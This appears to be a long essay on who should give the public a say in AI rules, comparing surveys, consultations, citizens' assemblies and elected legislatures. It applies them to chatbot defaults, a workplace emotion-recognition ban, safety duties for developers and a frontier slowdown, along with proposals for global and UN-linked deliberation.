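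Another objection is that companies treat users as if they were the public. The difference matters in an example from the October 2025 Spec, where a user asks for a letter that plays on the insecurities of his neighbour John, to turn John against the mayor. John has every reason not to want the letter written, but he may not be a customer. The objection about users applies much more to Anthropic's interviews than to OpenAI's study, which included people with different levels of AI use.

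Companies add to the problem when they use their own models to question people and interpret the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any of those societies, and the models tended to narrow the world's range of moral views. A model that leans this way could misread people from more religious or communal societies, even if no one at the company intended it.

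The most serious objection is that the company keeps a veto. Public bodies can also reject the advice they take, but voters can remove a government and have no such power over OpenAI's reviewers. The Spec also lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among the company's three goals, so a reviewer may reject a popular proposal because it would embarrass the company. In 2025 the veto seems to have kept the rules more cautious, as OpenAI rejected or postponed two permissions that many participants wanted and some customers would probably have paid for. This counts against the suspicion that the company listens only when it is profitable, but participants would have been just as powerless if it had overruled them to loosen a rule.

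A company can also stop asking the public. OpenAI's release notes list three further updates to the Model Spec between October 2025 and August 2026, on subjects including mental health, emotional reliance on chatbots and the treatment of teenagers. None of those entries mentions public input, although they are brief and OpenAI says it takes feedback in other ways. Landemore wants Meta to turn its occasional forums into a permanent institution, which would at least make it harder for the company to consult people only when it is convenient.

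## Which method can justify which decision

OpenAI can stop asking the public about its Model Spec whenever it likes. Whether people could then fairly complain depends on why a public procedure should matter. Political theorists disagree about this, and their reasons support different methods.

### Citizens chosen by lot

*From citizen-consumers to citizen-legislators* (Landemore, 2025) compares three models of democracy. In the market model, citizens choose among competing politicians much as shoppers choose among products. In the forum model, citizens also exchange reasons in public, but elected politicians still decide. Landemore prefers the jury model, in which ordinary citizens, chosen by lottery, take turns deliberating and making law.

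One argument for choosing representatives by lottery is that the knowledge a government needs is spread across the whole population, and elections miss much of it because they fill parliaments with people who live and think alike. On this view, a lottery brings in a group that resembles the public, rotation stops its members from becoming a political class, and discussion lets them revise their first opinions.

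Defenders of democratic decisions often cite a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet to argue that large groups reason well. If each of 101 people independently has a 55% chance of choosing the correct answer, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 people, the figure is over 99%. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that this argument assumes a lot. People must judge independently, which is doubtful once they have heard the same speakers. They must also be right more often than wrong, since at 45% each, the majority of 101 would be right only about 16% of the time. Most importantly, the question must have a correct answer, and a question about values may not have one.

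The political philosopher Joshua Cohen raised a related problem in a symposium on Landemore's book *Open Democracy*. Landemore also relies on a theorem that diverse groups solve problems better, but the theorem assumes that everyone shares the same goal, and people arguing about AI often don't. Her claim that ordinary citizens reason well is therefore more convincing when they are looking for a workable rule than when they are choosing between values. For value choices, she has to rely more on the claim that these citizens represent everyone else.

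### Lafont's objection

In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) assumes for the sake of argument that a random sample mirrors the public when it first meets. The group's discussion is meant to change members' views, and it changes many of them. But people outside the group have not changed theirs, so the group no longer mirrors the public.

She thinks this leaves supporters of binding minipublics with two poor arguments. One is that the group should decide because its judgement is better, but by that reasoning a panel of experts might be better still, and it becomes hard to explain why uninformed citizens should vote in elections. The other is that the group should decide because its members are like everyone else, but discussion has made them less like everyone else.

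Suppose an assembly votes 70 to 30 to license AI models. A woman who was not chosen for it cannot know that she would have joined the 70, because the other 30 heard the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. If the vote binds her, she has to defer to people who may not share her values and whom she cannot remove from office, which Lafont calls blind deference.

Deferring to a minipublic is less blind if its members publish their reasons. In a Deliberative Poll in Japan in 2011, support for replacing the state pension with individual investment accounts fell from 69% to 29% as participants considered the risk they would carry. People who did not attend can weigh that reason too. Lafont replies that people who check the reasons for themselves are no longer trusting the minipublic. That is true, and it supports using a minipublic to inform a decision more than letting it decide.

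Lafont does see uses for minipublics. A minority could cite a minipublic's conclusions as evidence that people adopt the minority's view once they are informed, and challenge the majority to respond. In *Why Citizens’ Assemblies should not have Decision-making Power*, Lafont and Urbinati suggest that assemblies review proposals that civil society groups have collected signatures for. Public authorities would then have to discuss the proposals, or voters would decide on them in a referendum.

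Landemore also believes that her system would need referendums to be legitimate, so the two theorists are closer than they first appear. They disagree most about ordinary laws that never reach a referendum, which would probably include most AI rules.

### Elected legislatures

Lafont and Urbinati defend elections on the grounds that voters can punish politicians who ignore them. Members of an assembly chosen by lot never face re-election. They might follow their own odd opinions or do the bare minimum, as another contribution to GLOBALCIT's *Representing European citizens* warns, and other citizens could do little about it. On this view, only voters or people they can remove may make binding decisions.

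*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI models. It proposes using law to guide their behaviour because democratic lawmaking is, at least in principle, transparent and open to the public. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) objects to calls for more direct participation in AI governance. He argues that such participation overlaps with existing institutions and consumes resources in ways that lead to injustice. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

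A vote covers every issue at once, which weakens this theory. Few voters put AI among their top issues, so few legislators need to fear losing their seats over it. Landemore adds that elected chambers contain far too many wealthy, educated men to resemble the public. Elections, unlike lotteries, let citizens vote legislators out, but that power gives them little control over AI policy.

### Organised groups and open doors

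The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* identifies the public with lasting groups that form around a shared problem. Like Blumer, it treats organisation as part of what makes opinion count. It describes ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, Islamic centres and 500 child-care centres. The coalition helped to pass a large package of social legislation in 2023, although its allies had only a one-seat majority in the state senate.

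Groups like these expect to bargain with each other again, so each has a reason to compromise, and the losers accept a result because they may win later. A temporary assembly disbands, so it can't bargain this way or gain legitimacy by giving the losers a chance to win later.

But people have to recognise a shared problem before they can organise around it. Job applicants wrongly rejected by an AI system may never learn that others were too. Groups also differ in money and influence, so a bargain among those already negotiating may harm everyone else.

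An open consultation or referendum has a different justification, which the political theorist Daniela Cammack gave in the symposium. She argues that everyone who wanted to take part must have been able to do so before we can infer that those who stayed away were content to let others decide. A lottery doesn't support this inference, because most people never get the choice. The inference is also doubtful if few people heard about a consultation or if they had no time to answer it. Landemore notes that farmers rarely attended the assembly in ancient Athens.

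### What a majority may not decide

Each of these theories needs a limit on what the winners may do. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Andy Masley imagines a town where residents vote on everything that gets built. The town is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque, but most of their neighbours believe it would teach a false religion that sends people to hell, so they would probably vote it down. Careful discussion and a full turnout would not make that vote fair, because the Muslims' freedom to worship should not depend on their neighbours' approval.

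Real voters have made a similar choice. In 2009, 57.5% of Swiss voters approved a constitutional ban on new minarets, which is still in force.

Masley sees the same mistake in arguments about AI. He thinks it would be obviously wrong to forbid a product because half of people hate it, when a quarter like it and the rest are indifferent. But he accepts that people should control whether their neighbours have nuclear weapons, and that AI's larger risks may justify unusual measures. So a majority's right to forbid an activity depends on whether the activity harms others or merely offends them. People often disagree about that too. Masley doubts that data centres burden their neighbours more than other industries do, but many of those neighbours think they do. Measuring noise and water use would help settle that dispute better than a vote.

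A rule can also be unfair without violating anyone's basic rights. Suppose a city's AI system for detecting benefit fraud saves every taxpayer a little money but sends recent immigrants far more unnecessary requests for documents than anyone else. Most residents could approve the system knowing that they would never bear this burden. Officials who consulted the public would therefore need to report the immigrants' views separately, and could not use overall majority support to dismiss the immigrants' complaint.

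Some of the people affected, such as children, foreigners and those not yet born, have no vote. To include everyone affected, someone has to decide who is affected before the process starts. Steingrüber and Baum describe a general version of this as a bootstrapping problem. Any democratic procedure begins with rules that it cannot itself justify, and some of the people it affects may reasonably reject them.

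### Where experts' authority ends

Voting cannot make a factual claim true, so experts should settle some factual questions. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* would leave the diagnosis of a technical incident to specialists, because they have the knowledge and can work quickly, and because some of the information may be too dangerous to share widely.

Doctors can estimate how many years a kidney transplant would give a patient of 30 and a patient of 60, but their expertise cannot settle whether the extra years matter more than how long each patient has waited. *AI and Democratic Publics* recounts a dispute that illustrates this limit, over an algorithm for allocating kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donors' families joined them, and it took a decade to reach a rough consensus.

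One way to tell whether a decision depends on values is to ask whether two experts who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about what to do. Suppose they agree that another month of testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. They could still disagree about whether that is worth a month's delay for people who would benefit from the model. The test is harder to apply when experts also dispute the facts, as they do about AI's most serious risks, because their values may influence which estimates they find plausible.

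Some philosophers think experts can help with value choices too. Steingrüber and Baum discuss one method, which multiplies the score each moral theory gives an option by a person's confidence in that theory, then adds the results. Suppose someone is 60% confident in a theory that gives a ban a score of 2, and 40% confident in one that gives it −5. The total is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5, or −0.8. If having no ban scores zero, the method rejects the ban, even though the theory this person finds more plausible supports it.

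The calculation makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but somebody still has to choose the levels of confidence and put the theories' scores on one scale. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and the public may each be insufficient alone. They suggest, for example, asking the public which considerations matter, then letting experts add any that people have missed.

### Four decisions about AI

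A public procedure can provide evidence of what people think, reasons for and against a proposal, a recommendation or a binding decision. The table gives a defensible role for each method in four decisions. Here, "vote" means a vote by an elected legislature or the whole electorate.

| | Survey | Open consultation | Minipublic | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A chatbot's default on contested politics** | Evidence of which answers opposing sides accept | Reasons, such as cases where balance would mislead | Recommendation on which questions to treat as contested | Decision on outer limits only, such as a ban on covert persuasion |
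| **A ban on one use of AI** | Evidence of how widely people object | Reasons from those whom the use harms or helps | Recommendation on the ban and its exceptions | Decision, within the limits of basic rights |
| **A safety duty for the largest developers** | Evidence of support for the general idea | Reasons, including technical flaws in the draft | Recommendation on how much risk is acceptable | Decision on the duty, with the tests left to a regulator |
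| **A slowdown of frontier development** | Evidence of support under stated trade-offs | Reasons, including from people abroad | Recommendation on when to slow down and when to resume | Decision for one country |

Landemore would give minipublics more power than they have in the table, since she wants some of them to make law. Lafont would accept their recommendations only as a contribution to a wider debate in which other citizens can respond.

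### A chatbot's political answers

According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), people who ask Claude about politics should get accurate and balanced answers. The company can state that aim, but it needs a survey to find out whether people on opposing sides think the answers meet it.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 issues, such as abortion and gun control, without telling them which model had written each answer. The researchers ruled out any answer if another one pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. From the rest, they picked the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. Suppose the two sides' approval scores are 0.80 and 0.40 for the first answer, 0.65 and 0.63 for the second, and 0.50 and 0.50 for the third. The third has no gap,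 but it is ruled out because both sides prefer the second. The second then wins because its gap is smaller than the first's.

The answer that most often won gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. The two sides' approval of such answers differed by less than 5% on average. People rated them less than 10% lower than answers that took their own side. On average, liberals liked the models' ordinary answers more than conservatives did, except for Grok's.

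This is good evidence that people who disagree about abortion can agree on how a chatbot should discuss it. But the participants came from an opt-in panel, and they rated individual answers rather than a general rule. Stray and colleagues also deliberately chose disputes about values. On a factual question, an answer that pleased both sides equally might be false. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) warns that pursuing neutrality may mean including misinformation, and that declining to act can also favour a side. Someone therefore has to decide which questions to treat as open, and a minipublic could reasonably advise on that.

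A majority vote is a poor way to choose the default, because the winners could make every chatbot argue their case. Masley adds that the results might surprise people who call for democratic AI, citing polling in which more Americans viewed Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, positively than negatively. His argument against a vote is persuasive, but it does not show that the company should decide alone, since the default will reflect somebody's values either way.

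A default needs less of a public mandate if users can easily avoid it. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. This would not coerce people who could easily use another assistant or go to the shop, but it might coerce people if everyone had to shop through that assistant. However, switching does not help people who never use chatbots but are affected by the results of elections that chatbots influence.

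Companies can easily revise a default, so regular consultation suits it better than a single round. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a continuing public process for developing the document that guides a model. Landemore would probably welcome this, while Masley would worry that it imposes one set of values on everyone.

### A ban on reading workers' emotions

The EU's AI Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Workers can rarely avoid a system their employer has chosen, so deciding whether to allow one needs more public authority than setting a chatbot's default does. Researchers can test whether the software reads emotions accurately, but whether employers may use accurate software is a value choice.

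A survey would probably find that many people dislike the practice, but it could easily miss those with the most at stake. A consultation might draw responses from a worker with facial paralysis whom the software misreads, and from an autistic employee who uses similar software to understand colleagues and wants an exception. A minipublic could weigh such cases and recommend how far the ban should extend.

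The theories agree that the result should be binding but disagree about who may decide. Lafont would leave the decision to legislators or voters. Landemore could accept an assembly with the power to make law, as long as other citizens could call a referendum. Those who see organised groups as the public would give the decision to unions and employers' associations, which have to deal with each other afterwards, but this would leave out workers who have no union. If a practice violates a basic right to privacy, majority support would not justify it under any of these theories.

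### A safety duty for the largest developers

Suppose a law required the largest developers to keep the risk of a catastrophic accident below a certain level. Legislators can choose the level, and experts can design the tests. The two tasks are hard to separate because nobody can yet measure such risks precisely. A regulator that decides how much uncertainty to tolerate is also deciding how much danger to accept. It should publish that judgement so that legislators can overrule it.

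Himmelreich's preference for improving existing institutions fits this case well, because a regulator may have to update its tests every few months and could not convene an assembly each time. But many of the people who understand these models work for the companies that make them. Before the experts begin, a minipublic could help by recommending how much risk or delay people would accept.

The theories lead to different judgments of California's SB 53, whose sponsors gave up independent audits to satisfy opponents. If the public consists of organised groups, this was a normal bargain and likely to last. Lafont and Urbinati could accept it because voters can remove the legislators who made it. The bargain is harder to defend on Landemore's theory because ordinary citizens had little part in it.

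Elected legislators have the best claim to decide here, because they can impose duties on companies and voters can hold them accountable for the result. Poll support for audits gave California's legislators a reason to explain why they dropped an audit requirement, though it did not oblige them to keep it.

### A slowdown of frontier development

A slowdown is the hardest of the four decisions to justify, because so many of the people it affects live outside any one electorate. An American slowdown could delay a new medicine for patients in Kenya, but carrying on could expose them to a danger they never accepted.

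Americans are divided over slowing AI development if that could mean falling behind other countries. A minipublic could examine the trade-off and recommend which test results should trigger a slowdown and which should end it. It would also have time to consider what would happen if other countries refused to join.

Lafont gives a reason not to let the minipublic decide. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed that a commission including ordinary citizens oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians could not exploit public anger after a horrific crime. Lafont objected that this would inform the commission but leave everyone else as easy to manipulate as before. A slowdown that only an assembly had thought through could collapse for the same reason the first time a rival country announced a breakthrough.

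To reach people in other countries, Landemore proposes a consultation in three stages. AI platforms would first question people around the world and produce a draft within months. Participants would then discuss the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the text. She compares the text's status to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces, though governments that ignore it damage their reputations. The Kenyan patients could express their views through this process, but they would not have a vote. The consultation could not authorise a slowdown by itself, since even a very large one would leave out most of the people affected.

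A national legislature could bind the companies under its jurisdiction, but other countries would have to agree to limit theirs. The legislature could also set an end date for a slowdown. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that losers accept a decision partly because they may win later. If so, an end date would give opponents of the slowdown a fixed chance to reverse it. People who wanted a slowdown but lost the vote could also try again, unless the harm they feared had already happened and could not be undone.

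## Who should commission and run the process

If citizens are to advise on when AI development should slow down, somebody has to pay for their meetings, choose their speakers and reply to their recommendations. OpenAI could act on the advice immediately, but it has an obvious interest in what the citizens recommend. A university has less at stake, but companies and governments can ignore it. Surveys and consultations have the same problem, because the organisations with the power to act on a result usually have the strongest motive to influence it.

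One way round this is for the organisation that will make the decision to pay for the process and promise a reply, while people with no stake in the result run most of the process.

### The jobs inside a public process

| Job | What a self-interested commissioner could do | Safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paying | Threaten to withdraw the money if the process goes badly | Put the whole budget in a fund that someone else controls |
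| Setting the question | Leave out the option it fears | Have opponents help write the question, and let participants widen it |
| Recruiting | Favour its own supporters or customers | An independent recruiter, published quotas and a public draw |
| Briefing | Pick friendly experts | An oversight group drawn from opposing sides, and witnesses chosen by participants |
| Facilitating | Cut short awkward discussions | Facilitators it cannot dismiss, with outside observers in the room |
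| Analysing | Soften criticism in the summary | Participants approve the text, and outsiders can repeat the analysis |
| Publishing | Bury an unwelcome result | A contract that lets the organisers publish on a fixed date, whatever the result |
| Answering | Thank everyone and do nothing | A promise, made beforehand, to answer each recommendation with reasons by a deadline |

An organiser could easily rig recruitment without breaking any visible rule. Suppose the volunteers for an assembly are evenly divided over licensing AI models, and the sign-up form has asked for their views. A random group of 40 has about a 13% chance of including at least 24 supporters of licensing. If the organiser drew ten groups in private and kept the one with the most supporters, the chance of getting at least 24 would rise to about 76%. Quotas for age and education would not reveal this. Organisers can rule it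 out by publishing a numbered list of a thousand possible panels that all meet the quotas, then drawing one number in public.

Funding is harder to deal with because whoever pays for one process can refuse to pay for the next. Meta tried to give its Oversight Board some protection by putting an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust. The company cannot take that money back if it dislikes a ruling, but the board will need more once the trust runs low.

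An oversight group lets opponents agree on the briefing, as Colson and Ball did on the wording of their joint poll on SB 1047. This works only if the members really disagree. The Belgian panel's oversight committee included a Microsoft employee, which would matter less if a critic of the company had held an equal seat. Even a balanced group may settle for a bland programme if each member can veto speakers.

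Commissioners get the promised reply wrong more often than any other safeguard, usually by promising too much, as President Macron did with France's climate convention. A promise to accept or reject each proposal in writing within six months is much easier to keep, and anyone can check whether a government kept it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has drawn up similar rules for public authorities. *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making* covers eleven topics: purpose, accountability, transparency, representativeness, inclusiveness, information, group deliberation, time, integrity, privacy and evaluation. Claudia Chwalisz, who led the work, explains that the commissioner should phrase the task as a neutral question in plain language, announce the process before it begins, publish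 the briefing material and report regularly on how it is carrying out the recommendations it accepts. The OECD also wants a team at arm's length from the commissioner to run the process, with at least four full days of meetings.

These principles are voluntary, and the one on accountability only requires a commissioner to commit to "responding to or acting on" the recommendations. A government could therefore comply by rejecting all of them and giving its reasons. That is probably the right minimum for an advisory body, because a stricter rule would discourage governments from seeking recommendations at all.

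### Companies, governments and universities

Ovadya and colleagues argue against companies leaving all this to governments because developers are closer to the facts and can move faster than regulators, some governments are themselves undemocratic, and AI's risks cross borders. These are good reasons for companies to seek the public's views and act on them, but they do not show that companies should choose the participants or interpret the answers. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, asks companies to fulfil their stated commitment to democratic governance, and argues that any structure must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. A company could largely meet the first two requirements by hiring an independent recruiter and publishing everything. Accountability is harder because participants cannot remove executives who ignore them.

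A government can turn the public's answer into law, as Taiwan did in 2024. Fraudsters were using deepfakes of famous people in online advertisements, and the digital ministry, then led by Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do. From those who replied, it chose a group of 447 that resembled the population and split them into online tables of about ten. AI only facilitated the discussions. Tang says the main rule was that a member had to persuade the rest of the table before an idea went any further. A Taiwanese language model then combined the tables' proposals into one package. According to Tang, 85% of the members agreed with it, the rest said they could live with it, and several parties backed legislation. Within a year, such advertisements had fallen by 94%.

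This is one of the best examples of uptake on any AI question, though the account comes from the minister responsible. Scams fell, so the policy as a whole probably worked, but that doesn't show that the assembly improved it. The subject also made uptake easier, because hardly anyone defends fraudulent advertisements and the government was asking about other people's misconduct. A ministry that consulted the public on its own software for detecting benefit fraud would have much more reason to steer the answer.

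Parliaments are somewhat safer commissioners, because their committees include members of rival parties who can watch each other. The committees behind Climate Assembly UK had outside organisations run it. A committee has less motive to cheat than ministers do, but it also has less power to act on the results, because it cannot oblige ministers to do anything.

Universities and non-profits can ask questions that no company would pay for, such as whether anyone should build more powerful models at all. But they have interests too. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, for example, needs companies to keep agreeing to its forums, and many non-profits campaign for a particular outcome. Their main weakness is that no one has promised to respond to their findings. Snohomish County addressed this by dividing the jobs. Foundations paid, a non-profit recruited participants and facilitated, and the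 council asked the question and received the report, though it made no firm promise about what it would do next.

### Permanent bodies

All of these commissioners decide for themselves when to consult the public. East Belgium, a small German-speaking region, has given much of that choice to citizens. On 25 February 2019, its parliament voted to create a permanent Citizens' Council, which sets the agenda for temporary assemblies (Carnegie UK, 2026). The council's 24 members are chosen by lot from people who have already served in an assembly, and they rotate after 18 months.

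The council picks a topic and convenes an assembly on it. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, the assembly writes its own question, chooses which experts to hear and can demand extra sessions. Members then present their proposals to a parliamentary committee and discuss its response. Politicians must either carry out a recommendation or formally justify not doing so, and a secretariat reports to the council on progress. *The Ostbelgien Model*, a briefing by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, stresses that a law guarantees all this and that politicians have no control over the topics.

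That arrangement addresses Bourdieu's complaint about who chooses the questions better than any other procedure described so far. It also makes it hard for politicians to forget a recommendation, since citizens with time and staff will ask about it again. *The Ostbelgien Model*, by UCLouvain researchers who have observed the experiment since its conception, reports six assemblies in the first five years, most of which had gone through the full follow-up. But the region has fewer than 80,000 people, and an ordinary resident can easily meet a member of parliament. A national council would face thousands of competing topics and far better-funded lobbyists. A parliament could also abolish such a council by repealing the law that created it.

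Denmark's experience shows that this last danger is real. In 1985 its parliament created a Board of Technology to assess new technologies and encourage public debate about them. The board became known for consensus conferences, in which about fifteen lay people prepared over two weekends, wrote the questions, helped choose the experts and questioned them in public for several days. They then wrote their own report, in which the experts could correct only factual errors. After the first conference, on gene technology in 1987, parliament decided not to fund research on genetically modified animals under a new biotechnology programme.

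The board had a legal mandate, an independent secretariat and an international reputation, but no secure funding. A new government left its grant out of the 2012 budget, and parliament repealed the law behind it. The staff carried on as a non-profit foundation, funded largely by grants and commissioned projects, many from the European Union. The foundation can still run a good process, but it now has to find a client first, and parliament has lost a body that could raise unwelcome subjects without being asked. Norway still funds the similar board it set up in 1999.

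A permanent body for AI would need several years of funding at a time, ideally from more than one source. One source could be a levy on large developers that the legislature sets and no single company can withhold. The body could also build expertise that a one-off assembly lacks, but permanent staff who brief every panel may gradually come to steer them all.

### How much of the decision the commissioner gives up

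A commissioner can adopt every safeguard and still keep full control of the decision. The Democracy Levels framework, a scale from 0 to 5 devised by Ovadya and colleagues, measures how much control the commissioner gives up. At level 1 the public only advises, at level 2 the organisation keeps a veto, and from level 3 up it has no veto. At levels 4 and 5 it also can't choose when a process starts. An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. For example, the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts at Meta reach level 4, but its opinions on Meta's general policies are only at level 1.

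Anthropic's 2023 exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project was at level 1. Ovadya and colleagues say that to reach level 2, Anthropic would have needed to decide beforehand how to edit the public's statements and on what grounds to accept or reject the result. For example, it might have announced that every statement above a certain score would enter Claude's constitution unless a named committee showed within 60 days that it was unlawful or unsafe. A binding commitment to adopt the statements would have raised the exercise to level 3.

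Whether Anthropic should have gone that far depends on how good the process was. Ovadya and colleagues assess this under three headings. Process quality includes whether participants are representative, informed and able to deliberate. Delegation concerns whether the organisation can bind itself, legally and technically. Trust includes whether the public knows about the process and whether watchdogs monitor it.

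The 2023 exercise was fairly transparent but weak in other ways. It included only Americans who already followed AI news, and they voted on statements without discussing them. Anthropic also had no direct measure of how faithfully a model followed its constitution, so it could have promised to adopt the text, but not that the model would follow it. Level 1 was reasonable for a first attempt. The framework is more useful for planning the next one, because it shows which improvements must come before a binding promise.

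East Belgium's model fits the scale badly. Citizens there choose the topic and start the process, which are features of the highest levels, but parliament can reject everything they propose. Strictly speaking, that puts the model at level 1, the same as a company forum whose sponsor sets the question and ignores the answer. The scale cannot distinguish the two cases because it uses a single number for two separate powers, control of the agenda and control of the outcome.

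### Landemore's plan to begin on the companies' platforms

No commissioner of this kind exists for the world as a whole, although people everywhere will feel the effects of AI. Landemore, Sorota and Tang called for a global assembly alongside local ones in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). In August 2026 Landemore still preferred that approach but feared it would take too long. Landemore's three-stage plan therefore starts with the quickest step, a consultation on the main chatbot platforms, and moves on to online discussion and then citizens' assemblies as time allows. In the first stage, AI models would ask people what they want the technology to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. In the second, participants would correct the reasons the models had supplied and might replace whole recommendations. The third would end with a global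 assembly.

Under the plan, organisers would break the results down by region to limit bias, so that a preference for data privacy in the West, for example, did not hide a preference for development and national control of data in Africa and India. Several models could also work on the draft together and record where they differed, though Landemore concedes that a few laboratories would still control all of them. Governments would fund the third stage and give it official standing, and the United Nations would convene the global assembly, partly to ensure that technology companies did not end up owning a process they had begun.

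The plan's great advantage is speed, and the companies reach a billion users a month. But that is about an eighth of humanity, and the leading American chatbots are not officially available in China. Landemore also appeals to Chinese technology leaders. Without them, the first draft would leave out most people in China, who make up a sixth of the world's population.

The order of the stages also matters. An existing text shapes the discussion of its replacement because participants tend to edit what is in front of them. If governments never pay for the third stage, the companies' draft will be the only one, and a company could cite it for years as the will of the world. Landemore sees this danger and hopes that the later stages will begin before the first draft becomes entrenched, but the plan doesn't require this.

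### An assembly independent of the laboratories

Seven weeks later, Landemore and Tang made a proposal that seems to point the other way. They called for a citizens' assembly on the pace of AI development, independent of both laboratories and governments. Their starting point was that in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed within hours of each other that frontier AI development needed pacing, yet neither could safely slow down alone.

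They compare this to a stag hunt, a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Suppose a slowdown that everyone joins is worth 4 to each company, racing is worth 2 whatever the others do, and slowing down while any rival races is worth nothing. Every company then prefers the joint slowdown, but they may still race if they doubt that the others will join. With one rival, a company should slow down if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. With five rivals acting independently, it would need to be about 87% sure of each one, because 0.87⁵ is roughly one half.

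Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies and countries need assurance more than force. Inspectors have to verify what each laboratory is doing, and someone every side believes has to attest to it. The independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of this verification. But the laboratories engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so rival companies have limited reason to trust their verdict, and rival governments have even less.

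Assurance alone can work only if the game is a stag hunt. If racing while everyone else slowed down were worth 5 instead of 2, each company would do best to race whatever its rivals did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, which requires some form of enforcement. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because it could ruin the leading company too. A company's executives will agree only if they take that danger seriously enough. Austin quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for AI's benefits, which suggests that not everyone weighs the danger the same way.

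The September argument also weakens the case for the August plan. If an evaluator engaged by Anthropic cannot reassure Beijing, a draft constitution that Claude compiles from its own users' answers probably cannot either. But the two proposals have different purposes. The August plan is meant to find out what people want from AI, and even a biased collection of answers can reveal hopes and fears that nobody had considered. The September proposal needs a body whose judgement rivals will accept when billions of dollars depend on it, so suspected bias is nearly as damaging as actual bias.

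Dividing the jobs between the companies and an independent body would remove much of the conflict of interest. The companies could invite people and host the conversations, which only they can do at that scale. The independent body would write the questions, hold the answers, and commission and publish several analyses, so the companies would not control the account of what people said. It would also recruit separately among people who do not use chatbots. The companies would have to hand over data they normally guard closely, and participants would have to consent to that.

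Independence from governments is harder. An assembly meant to reassure both the US and Chinese governments needs members from both countries. The Chinese members would return to a state that punishes some kinds of speech, and American members might face pressure too. Organisers can hide members' names, but they cannot recruit openly in a country whose government does not allow it.

### Five designs and a campaign at the United Nations

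Landemore's proposals are not the only ones. In 2024 Connected by Data, a British non-profit that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, set out five designs for global deliberation on AI:

- a panel of citizens that reviews AI summits and scientific reports
- an independent global assembly on AI
- a series of dialogues held in many countries
- an online process that uses technology to gather and combine views
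- questions about AI added to deliberations on other subjects

The first option is modest but has a ready audience, because ministers already attend the summits. Adding AI to other deliberations would cost the least, but members would have little time for it. A series of dialogues has been tried on climate and energy. In June 2015, the Danish board, by then a foundation, coordinated meetings for about 10,000 people in 76 countries on a single day, using the same briefing material and questions everywhere. This made the countries comparable, but it also gave one team in Copenhagen a great deal of influence over the briefing. An independent assembly gives members the most time together but has the fewest places. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) argue for one and report that an assembly was already being set up to work on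 climate first.

In 2026 a campaign combined several of these ideas in its call for a "citizens' track", a permanent link between public deliberation and international talks on AI. The campaign targeted the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which governments agreed to create in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The Dialogue first met in Geneva for two days in July 2026. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) call it a rare opportunity at a time when other routes to international cooperation are shrinking.

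The campaign began with an online workshop in March. Connected by Data held it with the Swiss foreign ministry and the Iswe Foundation, according to its *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). One of the organisers' models was a citizens' track on climate launched at the COP30 summit in 2025. Their white paper came out on 6 July, as the Dialogue opened, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026).

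In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks those who run the global talks to create "docking points", set moments at which they hear and consider evidence from public deliberations around the world. Davies also asks funders to pay for both community assemblies and the institutions that connect them to the talks, and practitioners to share good briefing material. Many local groups would begin the work and the UN would make room for their conclusions, which reverses the usual order of a global assembly.

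The campaign has gained supporters faster than it has gained commitments. Its website, Citizens' Track on AI, lists more than thirty organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and groups in India, Uganda and Senegal. In September the site advertised workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The campaign's next opportunities are the Dialogue's 2027 session in New York and an AI summit in Switzerland the same year.

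### No electorate, and nobody bound to answer

Organisers can choose members for a global assembly without a global register of voters, which partly answers the objection to all these plans that the world has no electorate. In 2021, the organisers of a global assembly on climate drew 100 locations by lottery, giving more populous places a better chance, and local groups then recruited people there.

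Global scale makes it hard to give a citizens' assembly authority. In a group of 100 that matched the world's population, about 18 members would come from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. Most countries would have none. Each member would stand for some 82 million people, nearly all of whom would never hear of the assembly or be able to replace its members. Lafont's worry about blind deference is already serious when 40 residents advise a county whose newspaper reports on them. It is more serious globally, because there is hardly any shared public debate in which outsiders could examine the assembly's reasons and reply.

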